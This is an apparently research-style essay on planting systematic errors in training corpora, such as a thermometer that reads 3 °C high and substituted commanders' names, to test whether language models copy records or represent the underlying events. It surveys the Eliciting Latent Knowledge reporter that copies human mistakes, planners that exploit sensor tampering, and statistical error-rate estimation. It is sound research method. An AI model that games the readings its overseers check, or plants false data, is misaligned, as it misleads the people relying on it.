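# Planting systematic recording errors in training corpora to test what language models learn

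## What a planted recording error is and what a model could learn from it

Much of the text that language models learn from is a record of something, such as a temperature, a sale, a battle or a patient's pulse, and some of these records are wrong. A planted recording error is a wrong record that an experimenter deliberately puts into a model's training documents, following a known rule, to find out what the model learns from them. The model might learn only the records, or it might also learn something about the events behind them. It is hard to tell which with ordinary text, because nobody has a list of its errors.

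Suppose a weather station's thermometer always reads 3 °C too high, and every hour an observer copies the reading into a log. On one January night the air is at −1 °C, so the thermometer reads 2 °C and the observer writes down 2 °C. After years of such entries, someone trains a language model on the log. The experiment tests what the model writes when it continues a page of the log, and what it answers when a person asks how cold it was that night.

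### Events, records and recorders

The *event* is what happened in the world that the documents describe, in this case air at −1 °C, and the experimenter knows it. The *record* is the version of the event in a document, in this case the 2 °C in the log. The *recorder* is whatever turns events into records. On the hill it is the thermometer, but it could also be a medieval scribe who always makes the same mistake with his numerals.

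A *systematic error* is a misrecording that follows a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the event and the rule can compute the record. A *random error* differs each time, and nothing in the text predicts it. The distinction comes from measurement science. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". A thermometer that reads 3 °C high by day and 1 °C high by night therefore also has a systematic error. Anyone who knows the rule can correct for it, on the hill by subtracting 3 °C. Random error, in the JCGM definition, varies unpredictably, and people generally assume that it averages out to zero. Many readings from an imprecise but unbiased thermometer will therefore centre on the real temperature. Taking more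 readings at the hill station makes the average look more reliable but leaves it 3 °C too high.

### How training treats a wrong number

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word, a number) that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on an enormous general corpus. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts.

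*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as an attempt to match the distribution of text in a corpus that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". On this account, a perfect pretrained model would produce each kind of text, including mistakes, exactly as often as the corpus does.

The usual penalty, or *loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose the air temperature was −1 but the log has "2". One model gives 90% to "2" and 5% to "−1", while another gives 5% to "2" and 90% to "−1". The first model's loss is about 0.11 and the second's is about 3.00, nearly thirty times as large, even though the second model favoured the true temperature. Over thousands of lines, this difference pushes a model strongly and steadily towards copying the error.

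So when a trained model continues the log with 2 °C, it has done what training rewards, and the wrong value doesn't show that the model failed to learn about the event. A meteorologist who knew all about the faulty thermometer and had to guess the log's next line would also write 2 °C.

The copied value isn't evidence of hidden knowledge of the true air temperature either. One model might estimate that temperature from the season, the hour and the earlier lines, and then add three. Another might learn how the logged numbers tend to change from hour to hour and never represent the air temperature. The two could make identical predictions within the log, so training on the log alone wouldn't favor either unless one were easier to learn. For the data to favor the first model, the corpus must contain other evidence about the air temperature, such as a farmer's diary that mentions ice on the trough.

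### Three outcomes

The experiment therefore needs two kinds of request. One gives the model part of the log and lets it carry on. The other asks about the event. For the January night, the outcomes that matter look like this:

| Outcome | The model continues the log | The model answers "How cold was it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| Correction | −1 °C | −1 °C |
| Double representation | 2 °C | −1 °C |

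In *reproduction*, the model gives the recorded value even when a person asks about the event itself, so its answers show no sign that it distinguishes the log from the weather. In *correction*, the model gives the true value even when it is continuing the faulty station's own record. In *double representation*, the model writes 2 °C when continuing the log but answers −1 °C when asked about the event, so it must carry some information about both the air temperature and the station's error.

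Training on the log directly penalizes correction, since a model that corrects the error incurs the large penalty on line after line. One would expect correction mainly where the faulty log makes up a small part of the training text, or where the model had already learned the events well. The most interesting distinction is between reproduction and double representation, because a model of either kind can predict the log equally well.

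A fourth combination is possible in principle, with the true value in the log and the recorded value in the answer. It's hard to see why training would produce it.

A model can also give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the thermometer. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make some errors even if its corpus contains none, especially about arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A single night's temperature is a similar kind of fact. A model that answers 5 °C or −4 °C for the January night is probably guessing, and its answer should not be counted as reproduction of the planted error. Reproduction can be distinguished from guessing because it should repeatedly produce answers that are three degrees too high.

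The choice of test questions also has to allow for how the model was trained. A model fresh from pretraining treats "How cold was it?" as one more piece of text to continue. If the corpus is full of newspaper reports that took their figures from the hill station, the likeliest continuation is 2 °C, and giving that answer lowers the training loss here too. A model fine-tuned as an assistant has had some further training towards correct answers, since developers often use this stage to reduce false statements. That training may or may not correct an error that nobody has pointed out.

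### Where the question comes from

This worry predates today's language models. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagined teaching an AI what a strawberry is. One person puts objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The designers want the AI to learn about strawberries, but it has to predict the button presses. If the second person once slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, no theory of strawberries will explain the label, and the most accurate predictor will have to account for banana peels. Yudkowsky's general point is that causes closer to the label predict it better. He suggested testing this on a toy model whose labeller would "sometimes make mistakes in a regular way", which is very nearly a planted systematic error.

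The best-known version of the problem is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI guarding a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries those actions out. The AI then picks the actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage also looks good if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

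Christiano and colleagues argue that in such a case the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering. It correctly predicted what the camera would show after the camera had stopped showing the room, and it could hardly do that without representing the tampering somewhere. They ask how to extract this knowledge. The obvious method is to train an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions about the room, using cases in which people are sure of the answer. That training could produce two very different reporters. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's own picture of the room into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and answers with that. The two agree on every training case as long as the people who supply the training answers are never wrong. When those people make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower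 loss, because it "correctly copies the mistake". An appendix to the report extends this to any systematic error in the answers.

The errors in that argument are human answers to questions, whereas those on the hill are instrument readings in the text the model learns to predict, so the argument applies only by analogy. It is also somewhat weaker here. The SmartVault's predictor has to represent the tampering because tampering changes what the camera later shows. A thermometer that has read 3 °C too high since the first page causes no such change, so a model can predict its log perfectly well without representing the fault. An experimenter who plants a constant error and finds that the model reproduces it has therefore learned little, unless something else in the corpus made the true air temperature useful for prediction.

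Christiano and colleagues were not especially worried about faulty data. They thought there were many promising ways to remove or tolerate it, and noted that a method needing only 10,000 examples to find the honest reporter can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. The planted log is a much harsher case because every line contains an error.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of a camera to language models, using the word for any operation that maps the world to data. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that produced the training corpus. Things happen, people write about some of them online, developers scrape and filter the pages, and software cuts the text into tokens. Pretraining trains the model to predict this camera's output. The hill station is one small part of the camera, and it distorts the data.

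Hubinger and colleagues claim that a good predictor has to model both the world and the camera, since the camera affects how the world appears in the data. Applied to the hill, this predicts double representation in a capable enough model. But they also expect a model to represent the surroundings of whoever produces the text in more detail than distant things, because simulating more of the world improves accuracy less and less. The air is one step further from the log than the observer and the thermometer are, so by this reasoning the model may represent it in less detail.

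Hubinger and colleagues present all of this as a way of thinking about predictors, and they admit that a language model could also be a loose collection of rules of thumb. A reader of the paper's forum version asked how literally to take the picture of a model that infers hidden states of the world from the text. In reply, Hubinger and colleagues called the inference and the network of hidden states "conceptual handles" and said they do not expect to find either one literally inside a model. Training on planted errors is one way to test how well the picture describes a real model.

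### Why it matters for forecasts

People want to use predictors to make forecasts, but a forecast of what will be recorded can differ from a forecast of what will happen. Something like this happened near Paris in April 2026. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, settled its bets on the city's daily high temperature using readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the readings jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April. On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was already falling when the reading rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. France's weather service suspected tampering and complained to the police. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected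 tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, reported winnings of $14,000 and $20,000 on bets that the high would be 22 °C. Nobody had confirmed the cause of the jumps at that point.

A bettor with a perfect forecast of the air on 15 April would have lost. The winning forecast was a forecast of the sensor. (Two sudden spikes are not a systematic error, of course, and no amount of training on old readings would have revealed them in advance.)

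The gap gets more dangerous once someone acts on the forecasts. As in the SmartVault problem, a system that chooses the plan with the best predicted readings will find, if it searches widely enough, plans that improve the readings but leave the world unchanged or make it worse. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a pure predictor of records is still very useful to people who don't let it plan, provided they remember what they are asking it. Because the model receives facts only through documents, a user can't simply tell it that a certain fact is true, but can tell it that a certain document exists and have it predict the rest of that document.

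Hubinger and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to get predictions about the future. A model asked for an article from 2050 may give its best guess about 2050, or it may write what someone today would write under a false date. Their informal tests on the GPT-3.5 models of the time suggested the second. One model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model rejected some articles dated 2050 but accepted them when they were dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues held their conclusion only weakly, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

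At the hill station, a gardener who asks whether tonight will bring frost needs the air temperature. If it is −1 °C, a reproducing model will answer 2 °C, and her seedlings will freeze. She could subtract three degrees if she knew the thermometer read high, but outside an experiment she usually won't know. An insurer whose policy pays out when the station's reading falls below zero needs the reading, and a correcting model would lead him to expect a claim that never comes. Only a model with double representation can give both of them the number they need, and only if each asks in a way that gets the right one.

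## When a corpus contains enough to tell the event from the record

Whether a model can distinguish the actual weather from what the log records depends first on the corpus. If two different accounts of the weather would produce the same text, training on that text cannot favor either one. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when any two accounts that differ on it also predict different data.

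To make this exact, write E for the event and R for the record. A recorder is then a rule that gives P(R | E), the probability of each possible record for each possible event. The thermometer that reads 3 °C high puts all the probability on a single record, so that if E is −1, R is certainly 2. A thermometer with random errors would spread the probability over several records. In a long log, each record r turns up with probability

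P(R = r) = Σ P(E = e) × P(R = r | E = e), summed over all possible events e.

The right-hand side has two unknown parts, the weather and the recorder. The log reveals only what they produce together.

### One recorder

Suppose that every document comes from the hill station's log and that the error is reversible, meaning that each record could have come from only one event. Each possible sequence of temperatures then corresponds to exactly one sequence of log entries, with the same probability. So a model that estimates the air temperature and adds three assigns the same probability to every page as a model that predicts each logged number directly from the earlier ones. Their losses are equal, and training on more pages from the log would not change this.

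Every reading in the hill station's log is 3 higher than the Celsius temperature. Every reading in a kelvin log is 273.15 higher, and nobody would call that log faulty. The hill station's log is wrong only because the observer wrote "°C" at the top, and a reader has to learn what "°C" means from something other than the column of numbers.

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, prove a related result about models that predict what an agent will observe next. If such a model writes itself a summary of the situation but can also reread the full history, it can predict perfectly even when the summary never changes and carries no information, because it can take everything it needs from the history. A language model that continues a log can also reread the earlier lines, so its accuracy on the log is weak evidence of whether it keeps track of the air.

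If a pretrained model is then trained only on this log and still answers −1 °C when asked about the January night, it cannot have learned that answer from the log. It may have learned enough about the region's winters in pretraining to detect that the log is always a little too warm for the place. That knowledge counts as independent evidence even though no document in the new corpus contains it. An experimenter can remove most of it by inventing the place.

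### Two recorders who disagree

In an invented valley, each day's temperature, T, is equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10. Station A logs T + 3 and station B logs T. If both logs appear side by side, training strongly favors learning how they are related, because a model that has read B's entry can then predict A's exactly instead of guessing among 21 values. This lowers the loss on each entry from A by about 4.4 bits (using base-2 logarithms, so that assigning 50% to what happened gives a loss of one bit).

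But the difference between the stations doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose that on a certain day A logs 2 and B logs −1. All of these accounts fit:

| Air temperature | A's error | B's error | A logs | B logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 °C | +3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 °C | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 °C | +2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Each account also fits every other day, as long as it shifts all the temperatures by the same amount. Adding stations doesn't help, because a hundred stations with constant errors would reveal ninety-nine differences between those errors and still leave one constant undetermined.

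The pond in the valley can show which account is correct. It freezes when T ≤ 0, and a farmer's diary records whether it froze. It froze on the day in the table, which is consistent with the first account but not the second, which puts the temperature at 2 °C. The third account is also consistent with that day, but it fails on another day when the pond froze, A logged 3 and B logged 0, because it puts the temperature at 1 °C.

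The argument works only for a reader who knows that water freezes at 0 °C. Without that knowledge, the pond would be one more instrument with an unknown setting, and the reader could keep the second account by assuming that ponds freeze at 3 °C and below. Independent evidence helps only if the reader already has some reason to trust its link to the event. An experimenter who invents everything in the corpus, including a scale no reader has met before, therefore has to explain in the documents what the scale's numbers mean.

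### What the pond sentences are worth

A reader who trusts A predicts ice when A logs 0 or lower, which happens only when T ≤ −3. The reader is therefore wrong when T is −2, −1 or 0, which is 3 days out of 21. Suppose the reader gives 99% to each forecast. The loss is 0.0145 bits for a correct forecast and 6.64 bits for a wrong one, an average of about 0.96 bits per pond sentence. A reader who knows about A's error and is equally confident averages only 0.0145 bits, so trusting A adds about 0.95 bits per pond sentence.

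A model can avoid about half of that loss by making less confident predictions, without learning anything about the thermometer. The pond has always frozen when A logs 0 or lower, and has frozen on 3 days out of 13 when A logs more than 0. A model that learned only these two frequencies would have a loss of about 0.48 bits per pond sentence.

If the corpus has one pond sentence for every thousand log entries, trusting A adds only about 0.00095 bits per entry to the average loss. When the context contains only one station's log and each day's temperature is drawn independently, no model can get below 4.4 bits per entry. Learning the truth about A would therefore lower the average loss by about 0.02%, too little to notice on a training curve. An experimenter who wants to know whether the model has learned it should measure the loss on the pond sentences separately.

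Pond sentences can be strong evidence even when they make up a small share of the corpus. To an ideal reasoner comparing the two hypotheses (A is right, or A reads 3 °C high), the total number of pond sentences would matter, but not the amount of other text between them. One report of ice on a day when A logged 1, 2 or 3 multiplies the odds in favor of the error by 99, and two multiply them by nearly 10,000. About one pond sentence in seven concerns such a day, so fourteen pond sentences would usually be enough. A corpus with a million log entries and a thousand pond sentences contains about 950 bits of evidence against trusting A, far more than it takes to specify a 3 °C error.

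Unlike an ideal reasoner, a training run makes many small adjustments, each of which lowers the loss on a batch of text, and most batches in this corpus contain few or no pond sentences. A model would probably learn the patterns in the log first and the pond later, and the run may end before it learns the pond. The arithmetic doesn't give the length of this delay, but it does show that if a model trained on rare pond sentences reproduces the error, it may just not have trained for long enough. The experimenter should repeat the run with more pond sentences before drawing conclusions about what models can infer.

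Choosing the days more carefully also helps. If the diary mentions the pond only on days from −2 °C to 3 °C, a reader who trusts A predicts open water every time and is wrong on half of them, which raises the extra loss from 0.95 to about 3.3 bits per sentence. Mentioning the pond only on days when trusting A gives the wrong prediction would go too far, because the pond would always be frozen and the model could learn that without using the temperature.

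### Burst pipes

Even a model that perfectly predicts when the pond freezes may have learned nothing about A's error. It could have learned that the pond freezes when A logs 3 or lower and, separately, that it freezes when B logs 0 or lower. These two rules give the same predictions as a single rule about air temperature plus an offset for A, so more sentences about the pond can't distinguish the two possibilities.

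A second consequence of the cold can distinguish the event from the record, provided the experimenter withholds some of the documents that would mention it. Suppose that pipes in the valley burst when T ≤ −5, and the corpus mentions this only in documents that quote B's log, never in any that quote A's. After training, the experimenter gives the model a page of A's log and asks whether the pipes burst.

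A model that has inferred A's offset predicts burst pipes when A reads −2 or lower, while a model that takes A at face value predicts them only when A reads −5 or lower. The two disagree only when A reads −4, −3 or −2, so a test should ask about those readings.

A model that has only memorised the link between A's readings and the pond has no basis for an answer. It will answer anyway, and may well apply B's rule because A's numbers look the same as B's. A switch at −5 could therefore come from a model that treats A's readings as accurate or from one that has only linked A to the pond. A switch at −2 is much harder to explain unless the model has learned the offset.

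Still, a switch at −2 shows only that the model can convert A's readings into whatever scale it uses for pipes. It might subtract three to get B's reading and then apply what it has learned about B, without having learned which station records the air temperature correctly. B's log and the air temperature agree every day in this valley, so the model's answers about pipes can't show which of the two it relies on. To find out, the experimenter can ask how cold it was, with a carefully worded question, or look inside the model for a hidden state that tracks the temperature.

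The withheld combination must also be something the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. Pretraining data includes text about frozen pipes, so a model might already predict when they burst. An invented consequence is safer, such as a valley flower that closes at −5 °C.

Having many kinds of consequence may also make a model more likely to learn the offset. With the pond alone, the memorising model needs two thresholds, one for each station, and the offset model needs one threshold and one offset, so neither is simpler. With ten consequences, each paired with both stations, the memorising model needs twenty thresholds, while the offset model needs ten thresholds and one offset. If training tends towards the more compact solution, the added consequences should favour the offset, but that tendency would need to be tested here.

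### Estimating error rates without the truth

Many corpora have nothing like the pond, so the only evidence about an event is what several fallible recorders wrote. Medical statisticians have long had this problem, because doctors often must judge a diagnostic test without knowing for certain who is ill. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when the true answers are unavailable.

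Their model assumes that every patient has a true category that nobody observes. Each observer has a table of probabilities, P(R | E), for how often he writes down each category when each of them is the true one. The observers err independently given the true category, so one can find the probability of a patient's ratings by multiplying the observers' probabilities together for each possible true category, weighting each product by how common that category is, and adding the results (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, 2023).

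The method starts with a provisional guess at each patient's true category, usually the majority opinion, and calculates each observer's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those rates to make a better guess, giving more weight to the observers who look more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". They applied it to five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

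Whether this can work at all depends partly on counting. Suppose each recorder only writes "frost" or "no frost". Every recorder then brings two unknowns, the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed frosts, and there is one more unknown, the true share of frosty nights. Against these the statistician has the frequencies of the possible combinations of records. One of the frequencies is not free, since they must add up to 1. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the count:

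| Recorders | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Walter and Irwig show that at least three recorders are needed, however many values a record can take. By their formula, two recorders with 21 possible values provide 440 free frequencies for estimating 860 unknowns, while three provide 9,260 for estimating 1,280.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two tests can be enough if they are applied to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six unknowns (four error rates and two disease rates) and six free frequencies, three from each population. Hui and Walter used results from two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium.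 They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis found very similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

Even with the unknowns matched to the frequencies, Hui and Walter found that their equations nearly always have two solutions, each the mirror image of the other. The mirror solution swaps the healthy and the ill, so each test is wrong whenever it was right before. Both solutions fit the data equally well, and Hui and Walter chose between them by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes the same point about labels for machine learning, and recommends choosing between the solutions by naming one annotator whose labels are informative. The two solutions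 are the yes-or-no version of the free constant in the valley.

Pullin and colleagues' software deals with the ambiguity by using a weak prior that each rater picks the correct category about 60% of the time. That assumption is sensible for anaesthetists but false for station A, which follows its rule perfectly and never logs the right temperature.

A planted offset is also a problem for Hui and Walter's design, which requires A's rate of missed frosts to stay the same from month to month. If A's readings are turned into records of "frost" or "no frost", A misses the frost whenever T is −2, −1 or 0. In a cold month with temperatures spread evenly from −10 to 0, A misses 3 of the 11 frosty nights, or 27%. In a mild month with temperatures from −2 to 10, it misses every frosty night, even though the thermometer hasn't changed.

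### When recorders share an error

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests, for which the assumption is less safe. It fails badly when recorders share a fault.

If the valley gains a station C, with a thermometer from the same faulty batch as A's, C also reads 3 °C high. Of the 21 equally likely temperatures, all three stations record frost at 8, B alone records it at 3, and none of them records it at the other 10. Dawid and Skene's model fits these frequencies exactly, but its explanation is wrong. It puts frost at 8 of the 21 temperatures, treats A and C as perfect, and has B raising a false alarm at 3 of the 13 frost-free ones. In fact, frost occurs at 11 temperatures, and A and C miss the same 3. The method can't produce this answer because it assumes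 that two stations that each miss 3 frosts in 11 will usually miss different ones.

More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The same thing happens if a hundred newspapers copy their temperatures from A, because they look like separate recorders but all repeat A's judgment.

Walter and Irwig describe a real case in which this may have happened. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. By the usual estimate, the second radiologist missed 36% of cases, against 24% and 25% for the other two, and had about three times as many false alarms. He may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the figures would also fit if the other two tended to make the same mistakes. Three recorders give seven independent frequencies for estimating seven unknowns, which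 leaves none to check whether the other two shared mistakes.

A fourth recorder provides some spare frequencies, but they are a poor guide to which recorders share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, of which the first two shared some of their errors among people with the disease. They fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence to about half a million simulated datasets, then applied the standard checks for shared errors. The checks flagged the first two tests as a pair in only 10% to 12% of datasets, depending on the check, and flagged the third and fourth, whose errors were independent, in 50% to 65%. The fitted model also tended to overestimate how well the first two tests detected the disease, typically by about 9 percentage points and sometimes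 by as much as 40.

Trusting one recorder without comparing it to others would be even worse. In simulations of five tests, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found substantial bias when the analysis treated an imperfect test as perfect. They recommend allowing for shared errors even when it is unclear whether there are any, because doing so reduced precision very little in their simulations.

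In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study language models that label texts, for example as toxic or harmless. They expect the models' errors to be related because the models share training data and methods. They prove that if the errors may depend on one another in any way at all, the observed labels are compatible with any share of true cases, from 0% to 100%, however many models supplied them. This is because the labels could come out with the same frequencies whether or not a case is true, and then any share would fit them perfectly. Requiring that true cases get at least as many positive labels as false ones doesn't help, because equal numbers meet that requirement.

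Even rough outside knowledge of the recorders' accuracy changes this. Suppose the valley's records show frost on 40% of nights, and spot checks with a trusted thermometer show that the records catch at least 80% of real frosts and are right on at least 90% of frost-free nights. Chen and colleagues' formula then puts the true share of frosty nights between 33% and 50%. If the share were above 50%, records that catch at least 80% of frosts would show frost on more than 40% of nights. The share can't be below 33% because, even if the records caught every frost, false alarms on at most a tenth of the frost-free nights wouldn't bring the total up to 40%.

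In the valley with three stations, diary entries about ice on the pond can serve the same purpose as the spot checks. If the diary mentions ice on a night when only station B recorded frost, a reader learns that A and C were wrong, and further agreement between A and C should not change that conclusion.

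## Choosing the error: consistent, random or governed by a hidden rule

Once the corpus contains independent evidence about the weather, the experimenter has to decide how the faulty recorder goes wrong. A model can learn some errors from a handful of examples and can't learn others at all, so the choice affects what a result will mean. Four kinds of error are worth considering:

| Error | Example | What it can test |
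|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | The thermometer reads 3 °C high in every entry | Whether the model extends a numerical rule to temperatures it has not seen |
| Fixed substitution | A scribe writes "Aldric" whenever the commander was Osric | Whether the model learns an error that involves no arithmetic |
| Conditional error | The thermometer reads 3 °C high only in sunshine, and the log mentions the sun | Whether the model connects the error with its cause |
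| Random error | Each entry is too high or too low by chance | Whether the results for the other errors depend on their following a rule |

### What each kind can show

A constant offset is the easiest error to score. Suppose a model is guessing and its answers scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 4 °C. Over 64 questions, its average answer would usually be within about 0.5 °C of the truth, so an average that is 3 °C too high almost certainly comes from the planted error. An offset also applies to temperatures that never occur in the corpus, so the experimenter can leave out every night colder than −8 °C and then ask about a night at −9 °C. Its weakness is that only the pond or some other outside evidence can reveal it.

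Substituted names need more care. Suppose that in an invented war Osric commanded 30 battles and Aldric commanded 70, and the scribe replaces Osric's name with Aldric's. The chronicle then credits Aldric with all 100, and nobody can tell from it which 30 are wrong. If the scribe swaps the two names instead, a reader who knows about the swap can work out who commanded each battle. Even then, learning how the scribe changes Osric's name doesn't teach a model how the scribe would change Edwin's. To test for a general rule, an experimenter could have the scribe always write the name of the commander's father. The corpus could then mention Edwin's father only in a genealogy, and the experimenter could check whether the model uses the father's name when it continues the scribe's account of a battle that Edwin led.

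A model trained only on the log can lower its loss by learning a conditional error. Suppose the thermometer reads 3 °C too high whenever the sun is out, and each hour the log notes whether it was. The air temperature changes by −1, 0 or +1 °C from one hour to the next, with equal probability, and the sun is out in a random half of the hours. A model that uses the notes about the sun can reduce its loss to about 1.6 bits per reading. A model that ignores them can't get below about 2.6 bits, however much of the log it has read, because it can't predict whether the next reading will include the extra 3 °C.

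Learning the error therefore saves one bit per reading, whereas learning a constant offset saves nothing. To save that bit, the model has to track something that changes smoothly while the logged numbers jump. That could be the air temperature or the air temperature plus a constant. For example, one thermometer might be right in cloud and read 3 °C high in sunshine. A second thermometer that is right in sunshine and reads 3 °C low in cloud would produce the same log if the air around it were always 3 °C warmer. The experimenter still needs the pond to tell which thermometer produced the log.

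Random errors provide a comparison for systematic ones. If the systematic thermometer reads 3 °C high, the random one should read 3 °C high or 3 °C low with equal probability, so that the errors stay the same size and only their predictability changes. If a model gives the true temperature after training on the random log but the recorded one after training on the systematic log, averaging out the errors would be enough to explain its success with the random log.

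### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared several kinds of error directly, though in mathematics rather than weather logs. Krestnikov has heavily revised the paper since it first appeared in March 2026. The models were trained from scratch and ranged from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Most of the problems involved multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations or differentiation.

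In the main corpora, each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The text doesn't indicate which is correct. In one version, the program that generates the corpus makes a fresh random mistake in each wrong solution. In another, it applies the same false rule every time. One such rule computes a × b as a × (b − 1), so 10 × 5 comes out as 40.

The experiments measure how a trained model divides its probability between the correct and wrong solutions. Training rewards an even split because the corpus contains equal numbers of each. A result of 50% therefore shows only that the model doesn't favor correct solutions when predicting text, and does not rule out that it can distinguish them from wrong ones.

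### Why one wrong answer is too few

Earlier versions of the study compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which is misleading. Suppose half the documents say that 10 × 5 is 50, and the other half give one of five wrong answers, each equally often. A model that just copies these frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 10% to each wrong one. The correct answer then beats any single wrong answer every time, with 83% of the pair's combined probability (50 out of 60). Both figures suggest a strong preference for the truth, which this model doesn't have.

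Krestnikov now lists every wrong answer the generator could have produced for a problem and adds up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

In the example, this gives 50 / (50 + 5 × 10), or 50%, as it should for a model that only copies frequencies.

The results for random errors depend heavily on the measure. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 59.0% when Krestnikov counted every possible error, but 77.6% when only the error that had appeared in the corpus was counted. Pair accuracy, the percentage of problems in which the correct answer was more probable than that one error, was 87.4%. The two simpler measures therefore overstate the excess over 50%, giving about 28 and 37 points instead of 9.

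The same thing could easily happen with a weather log. If half of a station's entries are correct and the errors in the rest are scattered over several values, the true temperature is the most common entry for each kind of night. A model asked for its single best guess would give the true temperature because no single wrong value is as common, and the experimenter would record this as the model correcting the errors. Measuring the probability the model gives to each value the recorder could have written is safer.

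Krestnikov's figures for written solutions may reflect this effect. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own answers, those trained with random errors factored expressions correctly 70.4% of the time, compared with 38.3% for those trained with a consistent false rule. Some of that gap could come from random errors splitting the wrong answers, rather than from training with them favoring correct answers more.

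### Random, consistent and learnable errors

By the corrected measure, the preference for correct answers over random errors is real but small. The figure of 59.0% varied by only 0.8 points between training runs, and a second, independent corpus gave 59.4%. On the main corpus, models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference. Training does little to correct a preference of this size, because moving from 50% to 59% raises the loss on the choice between correct and wrong only from 1 bit to about 1.02.

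With one consistent false rule, the preference for the correct answer disappeared. The correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from half to answer length. The false answers were about 0.6 tokens shorter on average, and shorter answers tend to get higher probabilities because a model multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens together. When Krestnikov compared only problems whose two answers had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

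In one exception, the models did shift probability away from a single-rule corruption. So a model can filter out a false rule even when the rule is consistent. An experimenter who plants an offset or a substitution should first test how well a model learns the rule from a corpus with no independent evidence.

Krestnikov's third kind of error follows a hidden rule, like the error of the thermometer in the sun. For each problem, the generator has several false answers and selects one either at random or by a rule that the model can learn. The measure adds up the same false answers in both cases. Across models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, replacing random selection with the learnable rule lowered the correct answer's share from about 55% to about 43%. At 474 million parameters, the share under the rule was 43.4%.

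These models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false answer the rule selected. The correct answer's share fell below half only because the other false answers also kept some probability. Krestnikov hasn't established why the share falls that far, and the two corpora differed in other ways. The comparison does suggest that models discount wrong answers much less when they can predict which wrong answer will appear.

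Whether a model can predict an error depends on the model as well as the error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied strong models trained on labels from weaker ones and found, unexpectedly, that the strongest students copied their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. In a further experiment, a simple classifier was trained on artificial labels containing mistakes it could imitate perfectly, mistakes made by adding random noise to the truth, or a mixture of the two. How well it recovered the truth depended heavily on the kind of mistake, not just the number. An experimenter who plants a complicated conditional error should therefore check that the model can learn it. A small model that can't learn when the thermometer fails will treat the failures as random noise, even if they follow an exact rule.

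### Substituted names in Wikipedia

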